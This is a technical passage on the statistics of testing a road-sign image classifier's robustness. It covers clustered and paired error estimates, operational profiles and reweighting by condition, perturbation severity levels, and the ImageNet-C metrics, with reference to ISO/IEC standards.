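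The correlation is rarely known, but an assessor can estimate its effect from the results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes how to do this for language models using clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group. Each group counts as one observation if its results always agree, and the adjustment disappears if they are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 without the adjustment. The difference was only about 10% on another reading test, RACE-H, so an assessor cannot use the same correction factor for every dataset.

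Hong and colleagues simulated what happens when an assessor ignores the grouping. They generated between 50 and 200 groups of 100 to 300 results each, with strong correlation within groups. When all results in a group were equally correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping often contained the true value only 20–40% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the grouping contained it 91–95% of the time.

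They also applied both methods to a classifier that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from phone sensors. It scored 0.774 on the final test, which used data from 25 people, and they tested whether its true score exceeded 0.755. Treating every measurement as independent gave a standard error of 0.004, which clearly supported that conclusion. Grouping the measurements by person gave a standard error of 0.020, which was too large to support it. They chose 0.755 to suit their small dataset, so the example shows how the method works rather than whether the classifier is good enough.

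Assessors should define groups at the highest level at which the data are independent. If several photographs show the same sign, and several signs come from the same drive, with the same weather and camera, then the drive is the group. Suppose the developers took the 2,000 night photographs on 40 drives, 50 on each, with a correlation of 0.05 between results from the same drive. The photographs would then provide as much information as about 580 independent ones, and the upper bound on the night-time failure rate would rise from 3.15% to about 3.8%.

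Clustered standard errors need many groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* reports that clustered intervals also fail to reach their stated coverage on small datasets. As with the normal approximation, the standard errors are zero if the network passes every test. In that case, the assessor can calculate an upper bound from the number of photographs instead of the number of results. If none of the 1,000 photographs produced a failure in any of its 50 versions, the upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Treating the 50,000 results as independent would give 0.006%.

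### Testing a performance drop

A measured performance drop contains chance error from both rates it compares. For the road-sign classifier's drop of 2.0 percentage points from day to night, the standard error is √(0.005 × 0.995/6,000 + 0.025 × 0.975/2,000), or 0.36 points. This gives a one-sided upper bound of 2.6 points, below the developers' limit of 3 points. If the night photographs came from 40 drives as described above, the bound would be about 3.1 points, and the developers could no longer claim to have met that limit.

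If the assessor tests the same photographs before and after a change, each photograph gives a pair of results. For example, the developers might artificially darken 2,000 daytime photographs.

| | Darkened: right | Darkened: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original: right | 1,935 | 45 |
| Original: wrong | 5 | 15 |

The failure rate rises from 1.0% to 3.0%. McNemar's test, one of the tests in TS 4213, uses only the 50 photographs on which the two results differ. If darkness made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 5 would then be less than one in 100 million, so darkness almost certainly harms the classifier.

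However, McNemar's test checks whether there is any drop, while the assessor needs to know whether the drop is below the draft standard's threshold. With enough photographs, even a harmless drop becomes statistically significant. With only 100, a two-point drop might come from just two photographs whose results changed, both for the worse. Even if darkness had no effect, two changed results would both be for the worse a quarter of the time. An assessor who took the lack of significance as evidence of robustness would reward developers for running small tests.

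A non-inferiority test fits the question better. It assumes that the drop is at least as large as the limit, and the developers must provide enough evidence to reject that assumption. Hong and colleagues use the test to compare two models on the same grouped data, but it also works for one model in two conditions. For the darkened photographs, the standard error of the drop is 0.35 points when the assessor accounts for the pairs, and the upper bound is about 2.6 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.44 points and a bound of 2.7.

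Pairing helps because some photographs are difficult in both conditions, so part of the chance error cancels. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

### Many conditions and repeated attempts

The draft requires an assessor to test each part of the domain against its threshold. Suppose there are 20 conditions, such as rain at night or fog by day, and the assessor calculates a 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

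Whether this needs a correction depends on the decision. If the network must pass in all 20 conditions, a network that is unsafe in just one of them still has at most a 5% chance of approval. Good networks fail too often under this rule, however. One with a 95% chance of passing each condition passes all 20 only 36% of the time.

A correction is necessary if the developers can select the successes, for example by releasing the network only for the conditions in which it passed. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the 20 conditions, leaving 0.25% for each. With a threshold of 1%, each condition then requires 597 failure-free tests instead of 299.

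The TS 4213 clause titled "Bonferroni correction" describes Holm's procedure. The assessor calculates a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis under test were true. They then compare the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This controls the same overall error as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences.

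The Bureau of Indian Standards edition also describes a less strict approach, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong findings among all findings. This approach is a poor fit for safety approvals because, if a "finding" means that the network is safe in some condition, it allows some of the approved conditions to be unsafe.

Repeated attempts, which the workflow in TR 24029-1 does not limit, cause a similar problem. Even with the bound rule, a network at the threshold has up to a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with new data. If the developers decide beforehand to allow five attempts, they can split the permitted 5% error equally among the attempts. Each attempt then needs 459 failure-free tests instead of 299.

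Restarting the count after every failure is worse. A network with a true failure rate of 2% needs about 21,000 tests on average to pass 299 in a row. The last 299 results would look like proof of a rate below 1%, although the full record would contain about 420 failures. An assessor therefore needs to see every test, including those from abandoned attempts.

### What TS 4213 requires

The specification's clause on statistical significance requires anyone making a claim about performance to take the test data into account, including "the number and distribution of samples available for evaluation". It only recommends that they report which significance tests they used, or say that they used none.

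The clause also describes several tests, most of which compare groups of results. For two independent sets of photographs, such as day and night, an assessor could use the chi-squared test or, for small samples, Fisher's exact test. McNemar's test is for paired results. Other tests compare the average scores or ranks of two or more models. None of them gives an interval for a single failure rate, even though the draft Part 3 compares a single rate with a threshold.

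The clause on the central limit theorem comes closest, since assessors can use the theorem to calculate an interval, but the specification applies it mainly to comparing accuracy scores. The specification also suggests that a skewed error distribution can come from a faulty model or a missing feature. This is misleading for rare failures. A good network with a true failure rate of 0.1% will fail on average twice in 2,000 tests, and the distribution of that count is skewed because the count cannot fall below zero.

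The reporting clause does not call for an interval either. It recommends reporting the source, size and composition of the test data, how reliable the labels are, and the numbers of correct and incorrect results. If a developer follows it, readers can at least calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval themselves. To allow for grouping, they would also need to know which photographs came from the same sign or drive, which the clause does not specifically list. It also does not mention failed attempts.

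### Newer guidance on error bars

Evaluators of language models have recently paid more attention to statistical uncertainty. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide that the agency opened for comment in January 2026. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark covers. The guide is voluntary and concerns language models, so it does not fill the gap in the ISO/IEC documents for a road-sign classifier.

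The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in July 2026. It advises evaluators to consider whether a test has enough items to detect the differences they care about, and to balance this against cost. Its guidance does not cover how to interpret results, including how to decide whether a score is good enough.

Lack of software has been one obstacle. *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library that handles grouped results, paired comparisons and multiple tests. According to the paper, every method in the library is decades old, but evaluators lacked a tested tool that works with the data they produce.

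In its February report, NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. NIST tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The statistical model often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions about the data, some of which assessors can check against the results. A network that fails only a few times in thousands of tests would provide little data for those checks, so a Clopper–Pearson bound on independent groups is easier to defend.

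## Which distribution should the test cases come from?

A confidence bound on a failure rate holds only for the distribution that produced the test cases. If the car encounters signs in different proportions from those in the test set, the bound can be wrong no matter how many photographs the assessor used.

Suppose a later version of the road-sign classifier has true failure rates of 0.1% by day, 1% at dusk and 10% at night. Its overall failure rate is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each condition occurs.

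| Source of the photographs | Day | Dusk | Night | Overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected use | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.37% |
| Use with more night driving | 82% | 8% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Balanced test set | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3.7% |

All three overall rates are correct for the same network. With a threshold of 1%, the network passes on the expected-use distribution and fails on the other two.

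### Domain, profile and test set

The intended domain of use is the set of inputs and conditions the developers designed the system for. Night driving belongs to the classifier's domain even if few owners drive at night. The operational profile adds the probability of each condition in actual use, here 90%, 8% and 2%. The test distribution is the one the test cases come from, and it may match neither the domain nor the profile.

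Developers often have good reasons to use a balanced dataset. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that training data is normally balanced because the network should do well on every category and because the future profile may still be unknown. A balanced test set also gives as much information about the night as about the day. But it is a mistake to report its plain average of 3.7% as the failure rate drivers will experience.

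A correct profile can still describe an average that matches no actual user. A night share of 2% could come from 49 cars that never drive at night and one that drives only at night. The fleet's failure rate would be close to the one in the table, but the night car's would be 10%. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, therefore advises choosing the profile according to the decision. An average profile is enough to predict the total cost of failures over many installations, but if a regulator must license each dangerous plant separately, each plant needs its own profile.

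### Where the operational profile comes from

The idea predates modern neural networks. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed it with two co-authors in a 1987 book on software reliability. Musa (1996) explains in *The Operational Profile* that its purpose was to describe how people use a system, so that tests and reliability measurements could reflect that use.

In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) define the profile as a program's inputs and their relative frequencies, and tell testers to select test cases in proportion to those frequencies. In slides for a training course, Musa (1999) illustrates this with a telephone service. Answered voice calls to customers without a pager have a probability of 0.18, unanswered ones 0.17 and fax calls 0.15, and the remaining entries bring the total to 1.

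According to Strigini and Littlewood, Musa put the average effort of drawing up such a list at about two person-months for a project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and a schedule of 18 months. He also reported that in one system, 20% of the operations made up 90% of the use, so testing those operations first made the system more reliable sooner. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue similarly in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that people testing neural networks who ignore the profile may spend their budget on failures that are unrealistic or that users will rarely meet.

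Musa and Ackerman also allowed the test distribution to differ deliberately from the profile. In what they called testing compression, testers leave out repetitive cases to find faults faster. Testers can correct the measured failure rate for this only if they know the compression factor. In Musa and Ackerman's example the factor is two, so the expected failure rate in operation is half the rate measured in the tests.

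A telephone service has a list of operations, so its profile is fairly easy to write down. For a camera, the inputs are images, and no list could give a probability for each one. An assessor has to describe the profile through a few conditions, such as light and weather, and choosing those conditions requires judgement.

### What the standards ask for

All three ISO/IEC documents ask for suitable data, but in different terms. TR 24029-1 asks for data that spans the conditions of interest but leaves its relevance largely to human judgement. It says some techniques can support that judgement, for example by using a network's internal representations of the data. It lists scale, diversity, representativeness and the choice between real and synthetic data as issues that can affect robustness, but does not detail how to obtain the data.

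ISO/IEC TS 4213 recommends that test data be "representative of the intended use of the system" and as free of sampling bias as possible, unless there is a specific reason for the bias. It warns of data that is skewed, incomplete or outdated. It also describes channel effects, which are traces that the collection method leaves in the data. If all the cat pictures in a dataset are sharp and all the dog pictures are blurred, a classifier can learn to separate them by resolution, and it would score well on a test set with the same flaw. The same could happen with road signs if the developers photographed all the stop signs with one camera and all the other signs with another.

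The draft Part 3 has firmer requirements. Developers must describe the data by its characteristics, and ISO/IEC suggest attributes such as nominal ranges, expected distribution, categories, missing values and noise. The assessor may split a large test set into regions but must justify the split, so that it does not skew the evaluation. In the draft's example, the assessor adds Gaussian noise to one copy of a dataset and uniform noise to another. This is fair because both copies contain the same underlying data. A split into "clear nights" and "everything else" would need a better justification, because it could hide failures on wet nights among thousands of daytime successes.

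A test set could be "representative" of a domain by covering every condition in it, or by containing the conditions in their true proportions. The balanced set is representative in the first sense and a random sample of use in the second, and their failure rates differ by a factor of ten. The draft supports both readings. Its description of a domain as a set of bounded attributes is about which values can occur, but its example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women makes the proportions part of the domain.

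These clauses on data do not require a numerical operational profile, limit how far the test distribution may depart from it, or specify how to combine results from different conditions into one rate. Two assessors could therefore follow them carefully and report rates of 0.37% and 3.7% for the same network.

### Sampling by condition and reweighting

An assessor who knows the profile can avoid this problem by testing each condition separately. Statisticians call the conditions strata and the method stratified sampling. If w is the share of a condition in actual use, p̂ its measured failure rate and n its number of photographs, then the overall estimate and its standard error are

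p̂(overall) = Σ w · p̂,

standard error = √(Σ w² · p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where both sums run over the conditions.

Suppose the assessor tests 1,000 photographs in each condition and counts 1 error by day, 10 at dusk and 100 at night. The unweighted error rate is 111 in 3,000, or 3.7%. Weighting each condition by its expected use gives 0.37%, with a standard error of 0.095 percentage points and a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.53%.

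This bound relies on the normal approximation, and most of the standard error comes from a single daytime failure. A safer method is to calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound for each condition, splitting the permitted 5% error equally among the three. The bounds are 0.60%, 1.91% and 12.2%, and their weighted sum is 0.94%, so the network still narrowly meets the 1% threshold.

The assessor can reuse the same 3,000 results for another profile. With 10% of signs at night, the estimate becomes 1.2% and the safer bound becomes 1.9%. Strigini and Littlewood recommend this approach for software with several modes of operation, since it predicts reliability in a new environment without new tests. Even if the new mix of day, dusk and night is unknown, this classifier's failure rate must lie between 0.1% and 10%.

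Sampling by condition can also reduce chance error. A random sample of 3,000 photographs from the expected use would contain only about 60 taken at night, and its standard error would be 0.11 points. The standard error is smallest when the number of photographs in each condition is proportional to w · √(p(1 − p)), where w is the condition's share of the expected use and p is its failure rate. In this example, taking 67% of the photographs by day, 19% at dusk and 14% at night lowers the standard error to 0.077 points. The assessor needs rough failure rates from an earlier test to calculate these percentages.

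Errors in the weights add to the uncertainty of the result. If the assessor estimated the shares from a log of 1,000 independent signs, the standard error of the equal-sized test would rise from 0.095 to about 0.105 points.

Reweighting assumes that the failure rate within each condition stays the same. But the night cases in the test set may come from dry country roads, while the van drives at night on wet streets full of shop lights. Dividing the conditions more finely would help, but the assessor would then need their joint probabilities. If it rains 20% of the time and 2% of signs appear at night, the share of signs that appear on wet nights could be anything from zero to 2%. Strigini and Littlewood illustrate the problem with hospital records. If 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, a test generator that treats the two as independent will make 4.5% of its patients pregnant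 men.

They also tell testers to exclude hand-picked cases from the statistics. An engineer may have good reasons to test a sign half covered by snow, but that case was not drawn from the profile. A cautious tester can still count the hand-picked cases that fail, since this can only make the estimate more pessimistic.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

Zhao and colleagues take the idea of weighted conditions much further. They divide the whole input space into small cells, estimate how often the network fails in each cell, and weight the results by the operational profile. The quantity they want is the probability of misclassification per input,

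λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate within that cell. Their main example is a set of points in a square, which a network must sort into two classes. The method has four steps:

1. Choose the size of the cells. Each cell should be so small that all its points have the same correct label. The closest points with different labels suggest a limit of 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues use cells with sides of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.
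2. Estimate the profile. They place a smooth bump on every observed point and add the bumps together, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height of the resulting surface at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives Opᵢ. This step needs no labels.
3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell. They draw random points from the cell, run the network on them and count the wrong outputs. The correct label comes from the data points in the cell. If the cell is empty, they use the label that the network itself gives most often there. If a cell contains points from both classes, they set its failure rate to 100%.
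4. Add up the weighted failure rates, combine the variances of the estimates and calculate an upper bound.

They also applied an adapted version to two sets of images: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average failure rate of cells | Average weighted by profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
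| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the square, the network fails mostly near the boundary between the classes. Many of the points also lie there, so weighting raises the failure rate. On MNIST, weighting lowers the failure rate by about two-thirds, because the most common cells are safer than the rest. On CIFAR-10, weighting makes little difference because the estimated profile is flatter.

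The low figure for the square is somewhat suspect. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data is a random sample of actual use. If so, the ordinary test error of 1.80% already estimates the same probability, and the cell method should give a similar result. Chance may explain part of the gap, and so may the rule for empty cells. The network's own vote determines the "correct" label in an empty cell, so a network that gives the same wrong label throughout the cell records no failures there.

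The upper bound is also too low. Zhao and colleagues report a 97.5% bound of 0.4899% for an estimate of 0.4891%. The values in their variance column fit the bounds only if they are standard deviations. If the value for the square were a variance, the bound would be about 0.88%. The calculation also assumes that errors in different cells are independent, which they admit is hard to justify. The bumps used to estimate the profile are 0.2, or 50 cells, wide, so neighbouring cells share nearly all their error.

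High-dimensional inputs are a more serious problem, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. With 250 intervals per dimension, three dimensions require 15.6 million cells. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if the range of each is divided into just two intervals, the number of cells has 925 digits.

Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers with a variational auto-encoder, a network that can also rebuild an approximate image from those numbers. They then test only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, and give no upper bounds for the images. As a cautious option, they suggest testing enough cells to cover 99% of the profile and assuming that the network always fails in the rest. However, this adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate, so no network could meet a threshold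 of 1%.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, tests a random sample of cells instead and weights the results. This gives an upper bound for images, but the formula includes only the error from sampling the cells. It treats errors in the estimated profile and in each cell's failure rate as negligible, and the profile is the hardest part to check.

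They tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For both, they compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples. This training made the underwater vehicle's network more reliable. On the robot, it lowered a standard detection score from 0.98 to about 0.81 (1 is perfect), and the results showed that the loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness. An assessor who looked only at small changes around each image would have missed this.

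The method is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions visible. For a road-sign camera, testing on real, labelled photographs from each of a few conditions gives a less detailed result, but an outsider can check it more easily.

### How far a wrong profile can mislead

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. For distributions P and Q over the same conditions, it is

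TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|,

and it equals the largest possible difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. "The network fails" is such an event, so the two failure rates cannot differ by more than TV.

The distance between the expected use and the use with more night driving is ½ × (8 + 0 + 8), or 8 percentage points. If the failure rate is 0.37% on the expected use, it is therefore at most 8.37% on the other. The actual rate is 1.2%. The bound is loose because it covers the case where the network handles all the signs that became rarer and fails on all those that became more common. If the assessor knows that failure rates within the conditions range from 0.1% to 10%, the change can be at most 8% of the width of that range, or 0.79 points, which equals the actual change here.

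The calculation covers only the mix of conditions. The distance between two full distributions of images can be 100% even when the change is harmless. If a new camera has a different resolution, for example, none of its images will be identical to an old one. The bound is then uninformative, even though the network may work just as well.

For very reliable networks, even a small error in the profile matters. If assessors show a failure rate below 0.01% on a profile that could be wrong by 1 percentage point, they can guarantee only a rate below 1.01% in use. More tests from the same profile could not bring that limit below 1%. Strigini and Littlewood note that an inaccuracy that hardly affects a claim of one failure in a thousand can invalidate a claim of one in a million, and that a wrong profile can in theory make an estimate wrong by any amount. Some authors say that the errors likely in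 practice do little harm, but Strigini and Littlewood found too little experience to tell testers which approximations are safe.

In 2019, researchers built a second test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers made clearly more errors on the new set, called ImageNetV2. An interval calculated from the original test set would not have allowed for this increase, because it covers only the chance variation from drawing different photographs from the same distribution.

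### Checking the profile in use

Once cars are on the road, developers can compare the assumed profile with the real one. In the draft Part 3, ISO/IEC describe this as checking that the domain in which people use the system is still compatible with the one in which it was validated. In 1989, Musa and Ackerman similarly suggested building usage meters into software products.

The assessor can check the shares of day, dusk and night without labelled images, because a car can record the time and the light level. If 2% of signs appear at night, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 20 night signs, and it would contain more than 30 only about 1% of the time. A count of 100 would show that the profile was wrong. The assessor could then reweight the old results and find a failure rate nearer 1.2%.

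Checking the failure rates within each condition requires labelled photographs. Suppose the developers label 100 night photographs every month and raise an alarm if the classifier gets 16 or more wrong. If the true rate is still 10%, they get a false alarm in 4% of months, and checking every month gives a 39% chance of at least one in a year. If the rate has doubled to 20%, they raise the alarm in 87% of months. If they instead chose photographs at random from all driving, they would have to label about 5,000 a month to include 100 taken at night.

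The draft's monitoring rule can miss a change that this check would catch. For monitoring, ISO/IEC require data representative of use but keep the thresholds from validation. Suppose the developers validated the classifier on the balanced set, where it failed 3.7% of the time, against an overall threshold of 4%. In use, it fails 0.37% of the time. If it later began to misread every sign at night, its overall failure rate in use would rise to only 2.2%, still below the 4% threshold. Separate thresholds for day, dusk and night would reveal the fault, and the draft's rule on testing each part of the domain supports using them.

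Profiles also change because of the system itself. Strigini and Littlewood observe that people use new functions in unforeseen ways, and that adding one feature can alter how often people use the others. Drivers who find the sign reader helpful in the dark may start to rely on it mainly at night. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the estimated profile continuously from unlabelled data and adding a detector for sudden changes. These measures don't help against an attacker, who chooses inputs without regard to any profile.

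## How are perturbations and their severity chosen?

Developers rarely have enough photographs of every condition, so they simulate some conditions by perturbing the photographs they have. A perturbation family is a set of perturbations of one kind that differ in one or more parameters, such as motion blurs of different lengths. Severity levels are fixed settings of those parameters, ranging from mild to strong. Whether a network passes can depend on the choice of families and levels.

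### From the domain down and from failures up

In the draft Part 3, ISO and IEC describe two ways to list perturbations. The top-down method starts by dividing the intended domain of use into parts. For a self-driving car, developers might divide the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions, then work out how each affects the camera image. The bottom-up method starts with perturbations observed in real data. For example, developers might collect reports of failures on the road and look for unlisted causes.

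Top-down work suits the start of a project, when there are no failures to study. Engineers using it would list snow even if the first test cars drove only in summer. Bottom-up work finds problems that the engineers did not think of. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, a page from the documentation of a robustness-testing toolkit, points out that some cameras switch to monochrome in low light. An engineer who had listed "darkness" might darken the test photographs but leave them in colour. The test would then miss any errors caused by losing colour, which helps to tell road signs apart.

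The annex on data perturbation in TR 24029-1 could serve as a starting list. Its headings in the table of contents (ISO, 2021) cover seven kinds of image perturbation: homogeneous noise, brightening, vibration and rotation, atmospheric turbulence, blurring, blooming, and smear. Blooming is light spilling from a very bright spot into neighbouring pixels, and smear is a streak that such a spot leaves across the picture. For sound, the annex covers attacks at audible frequencies and with ultrasound. Rain, snow and dirt on the lens have no headings of their own, so developers of a road-sign classifier would have to add them.

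Testers have to prioritize when the list of perturbations is long. For corruption robustness, the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 (DIN, 2020) has a clause on likelihood and impact analysis before its clause on robustness evaluation. Glare from a low sun might deserve more tests than light rain, even if glare is less common, because it can hide a sign completely.

### Three types of test data

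The draft distinguishes three types of dataset.

| Type | Contents | Road-sign example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common dataset | One collection that represents the domain, which software can then alter | 2,000 daytime photographs, to be blurred later |
| Instance-level contrastive data | Pairs that differ only in the property under test | The same photograph with and without blur |
| Set-level contrastive data | Two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal | Photographs from a parked car and from a moving one |

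ISO and IEC suggest searching existing data for pairs, as well as making them with software. For example, a fixed camera at a junction photographs the same signs on clear and foggy mornings. These pairs contain real fog, but the light and traffic will also differ a little. Adding artificial fog leaves the rest of the image unchanged, but the fog is only as realistic as the simulation. NRTK's *Atmospheric Turbulence Simulation Module* recommends its own physics-based perturbation for early screening, before heavier testing.

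### A blur test for road signs

Blur has several physical causes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) separates defocus, which depends on the lens aperture and the distance to the object, from motion during the exposure and from smoothing by the camera's software. These kinds of blur can look alike, but a network that handles one may still fail on another, so the developers should treat them as separate families. The rest of this example covers motion blur.

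The next step is to model the blur. Suppose a sign stands a distance Z ahead of the car and X to the side of its path. If the camera's focal length is f, measured in pixels, the sign appears f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image. As the car approaches at speed v, Z shrinks and the sign moves outwards. During an exposure of t seconds it moves about

b = f · X · v · t / Z² pixels,

and b is the length of the blur. With f = 1,200 pixels, X = 4 m, Z = 20 m, a speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h) and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is 3 pixels long. A sign 75 cm wide is 45 pixels wide in the same image.

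The developers can now define severity levels by exposure time, keeping the other values fixed. They blur 2,000 sharp daytime photographs at five levels and run the classifier on all of them. They also ask people to read a sample of the blurred signs. The figures are invented.

| Level | Exposure | Blur length | Signs people read correctly | Network's failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
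| Original | under 1 ms | under 0.3 pixels | 100% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5 ms | 1.5 pixels | 100% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10 ms | 3 pixels | 100% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 20 ms | 6 pixels | 99% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 30 ms | 9 pixels | 96% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 40 ms | 12 pixels | 71% | 41% |

The human readers check whether the correct label can still be recognised after the perturbation. At level 5, "60" and "80" often look the same, so many of the photographs no longer contain the information the network needs. The developers could leave this level out of the pass-or-fail test, or they could require the system to detect that it cannot read the sign. The draft allows for the second approach, where a system detects a perturbation and hands control to a person. The assessor then measures how reliably the system detects the perturbation.

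Plotting the failure rate against exposure time gives more information than testing any single level. The curve is nearly flat up to 10 ms, reaches 2.4% at 20 ms and then climbs steeply. A developer who tested only one level could conclude that blur hardly matters (level 2) or that the network is fragile (level 4). With a threshold of 3%, a possible remedy is to limit the camera's exposure to 20 ms. Night photographs would then be darker and noisier, so the developers would have to test the network against darkness and noise again.

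### From severity levels to a rate in use

The plain average of the five failure rates is 10.9%, but the levels are not equally common. Suppose that in the camera's logs, 60% of signs appear without noticeable blur, 25% at level 1, 10% at level 2, 4% at level 3, 0.9% at level 4 and 0.1% at level 5. Weighting the failure rates by these shares gives 0.76%. Level 5 belongs in this calculation even if the developers dropped it from the pass-or-fail test, because the camera will still take photographs that blurred.

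It helps to define severity levels in physical units that devices can record, such as a camera's exposure time or a car's speed, because developers can then count how often each level occurs. They can't do this for a level like "severity 3" unless it corresponds to something measurable.

### Testing combinations

The draft's rule on meaningful combinations can require many more tests when each perturbation has several severity levels. Suppose darkness, rain, motion blur, glare and dirt on the lens each have five settings (off and levels 1 to 4). There would be 5⁵, or 3,125, conditions. With 2,000 photographs per condition, the assessor would need 6.25 million test images.

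Software testers often reduce such numbers by pairwise coverage, choosing a small set of conditions in which every setting of each family occurs at least once with every setting of every other family. Here 25 conditions are enough. Let a be the setting for darkness and b the setting for rain, each from 0 to 4. The settings for blur, glare and dirt are the remainders when a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b are divided by 5. With darkness at 2 and rain at 4, for example, blur is 1, glare is 0 and dirt is 4. Across the 25 combinations of a and b, every pair of settings from any two families occurs exactly once.

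| Plan | Conditions | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every combination | 3,125 | 6,250,000 |
| Every pair of levels, other families off | 160 | 320,000 |
| Pairwise coverage | 25 | 50,000 |
| Each level alone | 20 | 40,000 |

All of the pairwise plan's 25 conditions, except the one with everything off, combine at least four perturbations. Many of these combinations will be unrealistically harsh, and a failure does not show which perturbation caused it. The plan also covers only a fifth of the possible combinations of three settings. When software can alter the images quickly, testing every pair with the other families off is probably better. Pairwise coverage makes more sense on a test track, where setting up each condition might take hours.

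The order in which perturbations are applied also matters. In a camera, blur happens in the lens or during the exposure, while much of the noise comes from the sensor afterwards. If software adds the noise before the blur, the blur smooths away much of the noise. Becker and colleagues note that one effect can visually mask another, and that a test protocol can record the order.

### ImageNet-C

The best-known set of perturbation families is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the ImageNet photographs. It contains 15 types of corruption in four groups:

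- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five severity levels, which gives 75 corruptions. Some types are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. If E(s, c) is the error rate at level s of corruption c, the corruption error is

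CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c),

where both sums run over the five levels. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over all 15 types. The table works this out for three types, using the published results for ResNet-50, a more accurate classifier.

| Corruption | AlexNet's average error | ResNet-50's average error | Corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80% |
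| Motion blur | 78.6% | 61% | 78% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57% |

The mean of these three corruption errors is 72%, and ResNet-50's mCE over all 15 types is 76.7%. These figures are relative to AlexNet's errors, so they aren't the share of corrupted images that ResNet-50 mislabels. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's average error gives that share, about 61%, compared with 23.9% for the original images.

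Hendrycks and Dietterich also give a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images. For motion blur, error rises by 37 points for ResNet-50 and 35 for AlexNet, so the relative corruption error is 107%. The average over all corruption types is 105.0%. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its performance drops slightly more, so the draft's two measures would rank the networks differently.

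### Are the levels comparable?

The same severity level can change an image by different amounts depending on the corruption. Becker and colleagues measured these changes on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls by 10 decibels when the average squared change in the pixels becomes ten times as large. At level 3, the ratio is 15.8 decibels for Gaussian noise and 26.7 for JPEG compression, so the average squared change is about 12 times as large for the noise. The strongest JPEG level changes the pixels about as much as the weakest level of defocus blur.

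The levels within a single family can also be out of order. For elastic distortion, level 3 is milder than level 1 on all three image-quality measures that Becker and colleagues used. A failure curve plotted against level number could dip in the middle for this reason alone.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors partly addresses this criticism, because it stops a harsh family from dominating the average. But it does not put the levels within a family on a meaningful scale. Becker and colleagues suggest keeping the existing levels but publishing their measured strengths. They caution that these numbers measure the size of a change, not how hard it makes the task. Fog, for example, scores as a very large change partly because it lightens the whole picture.

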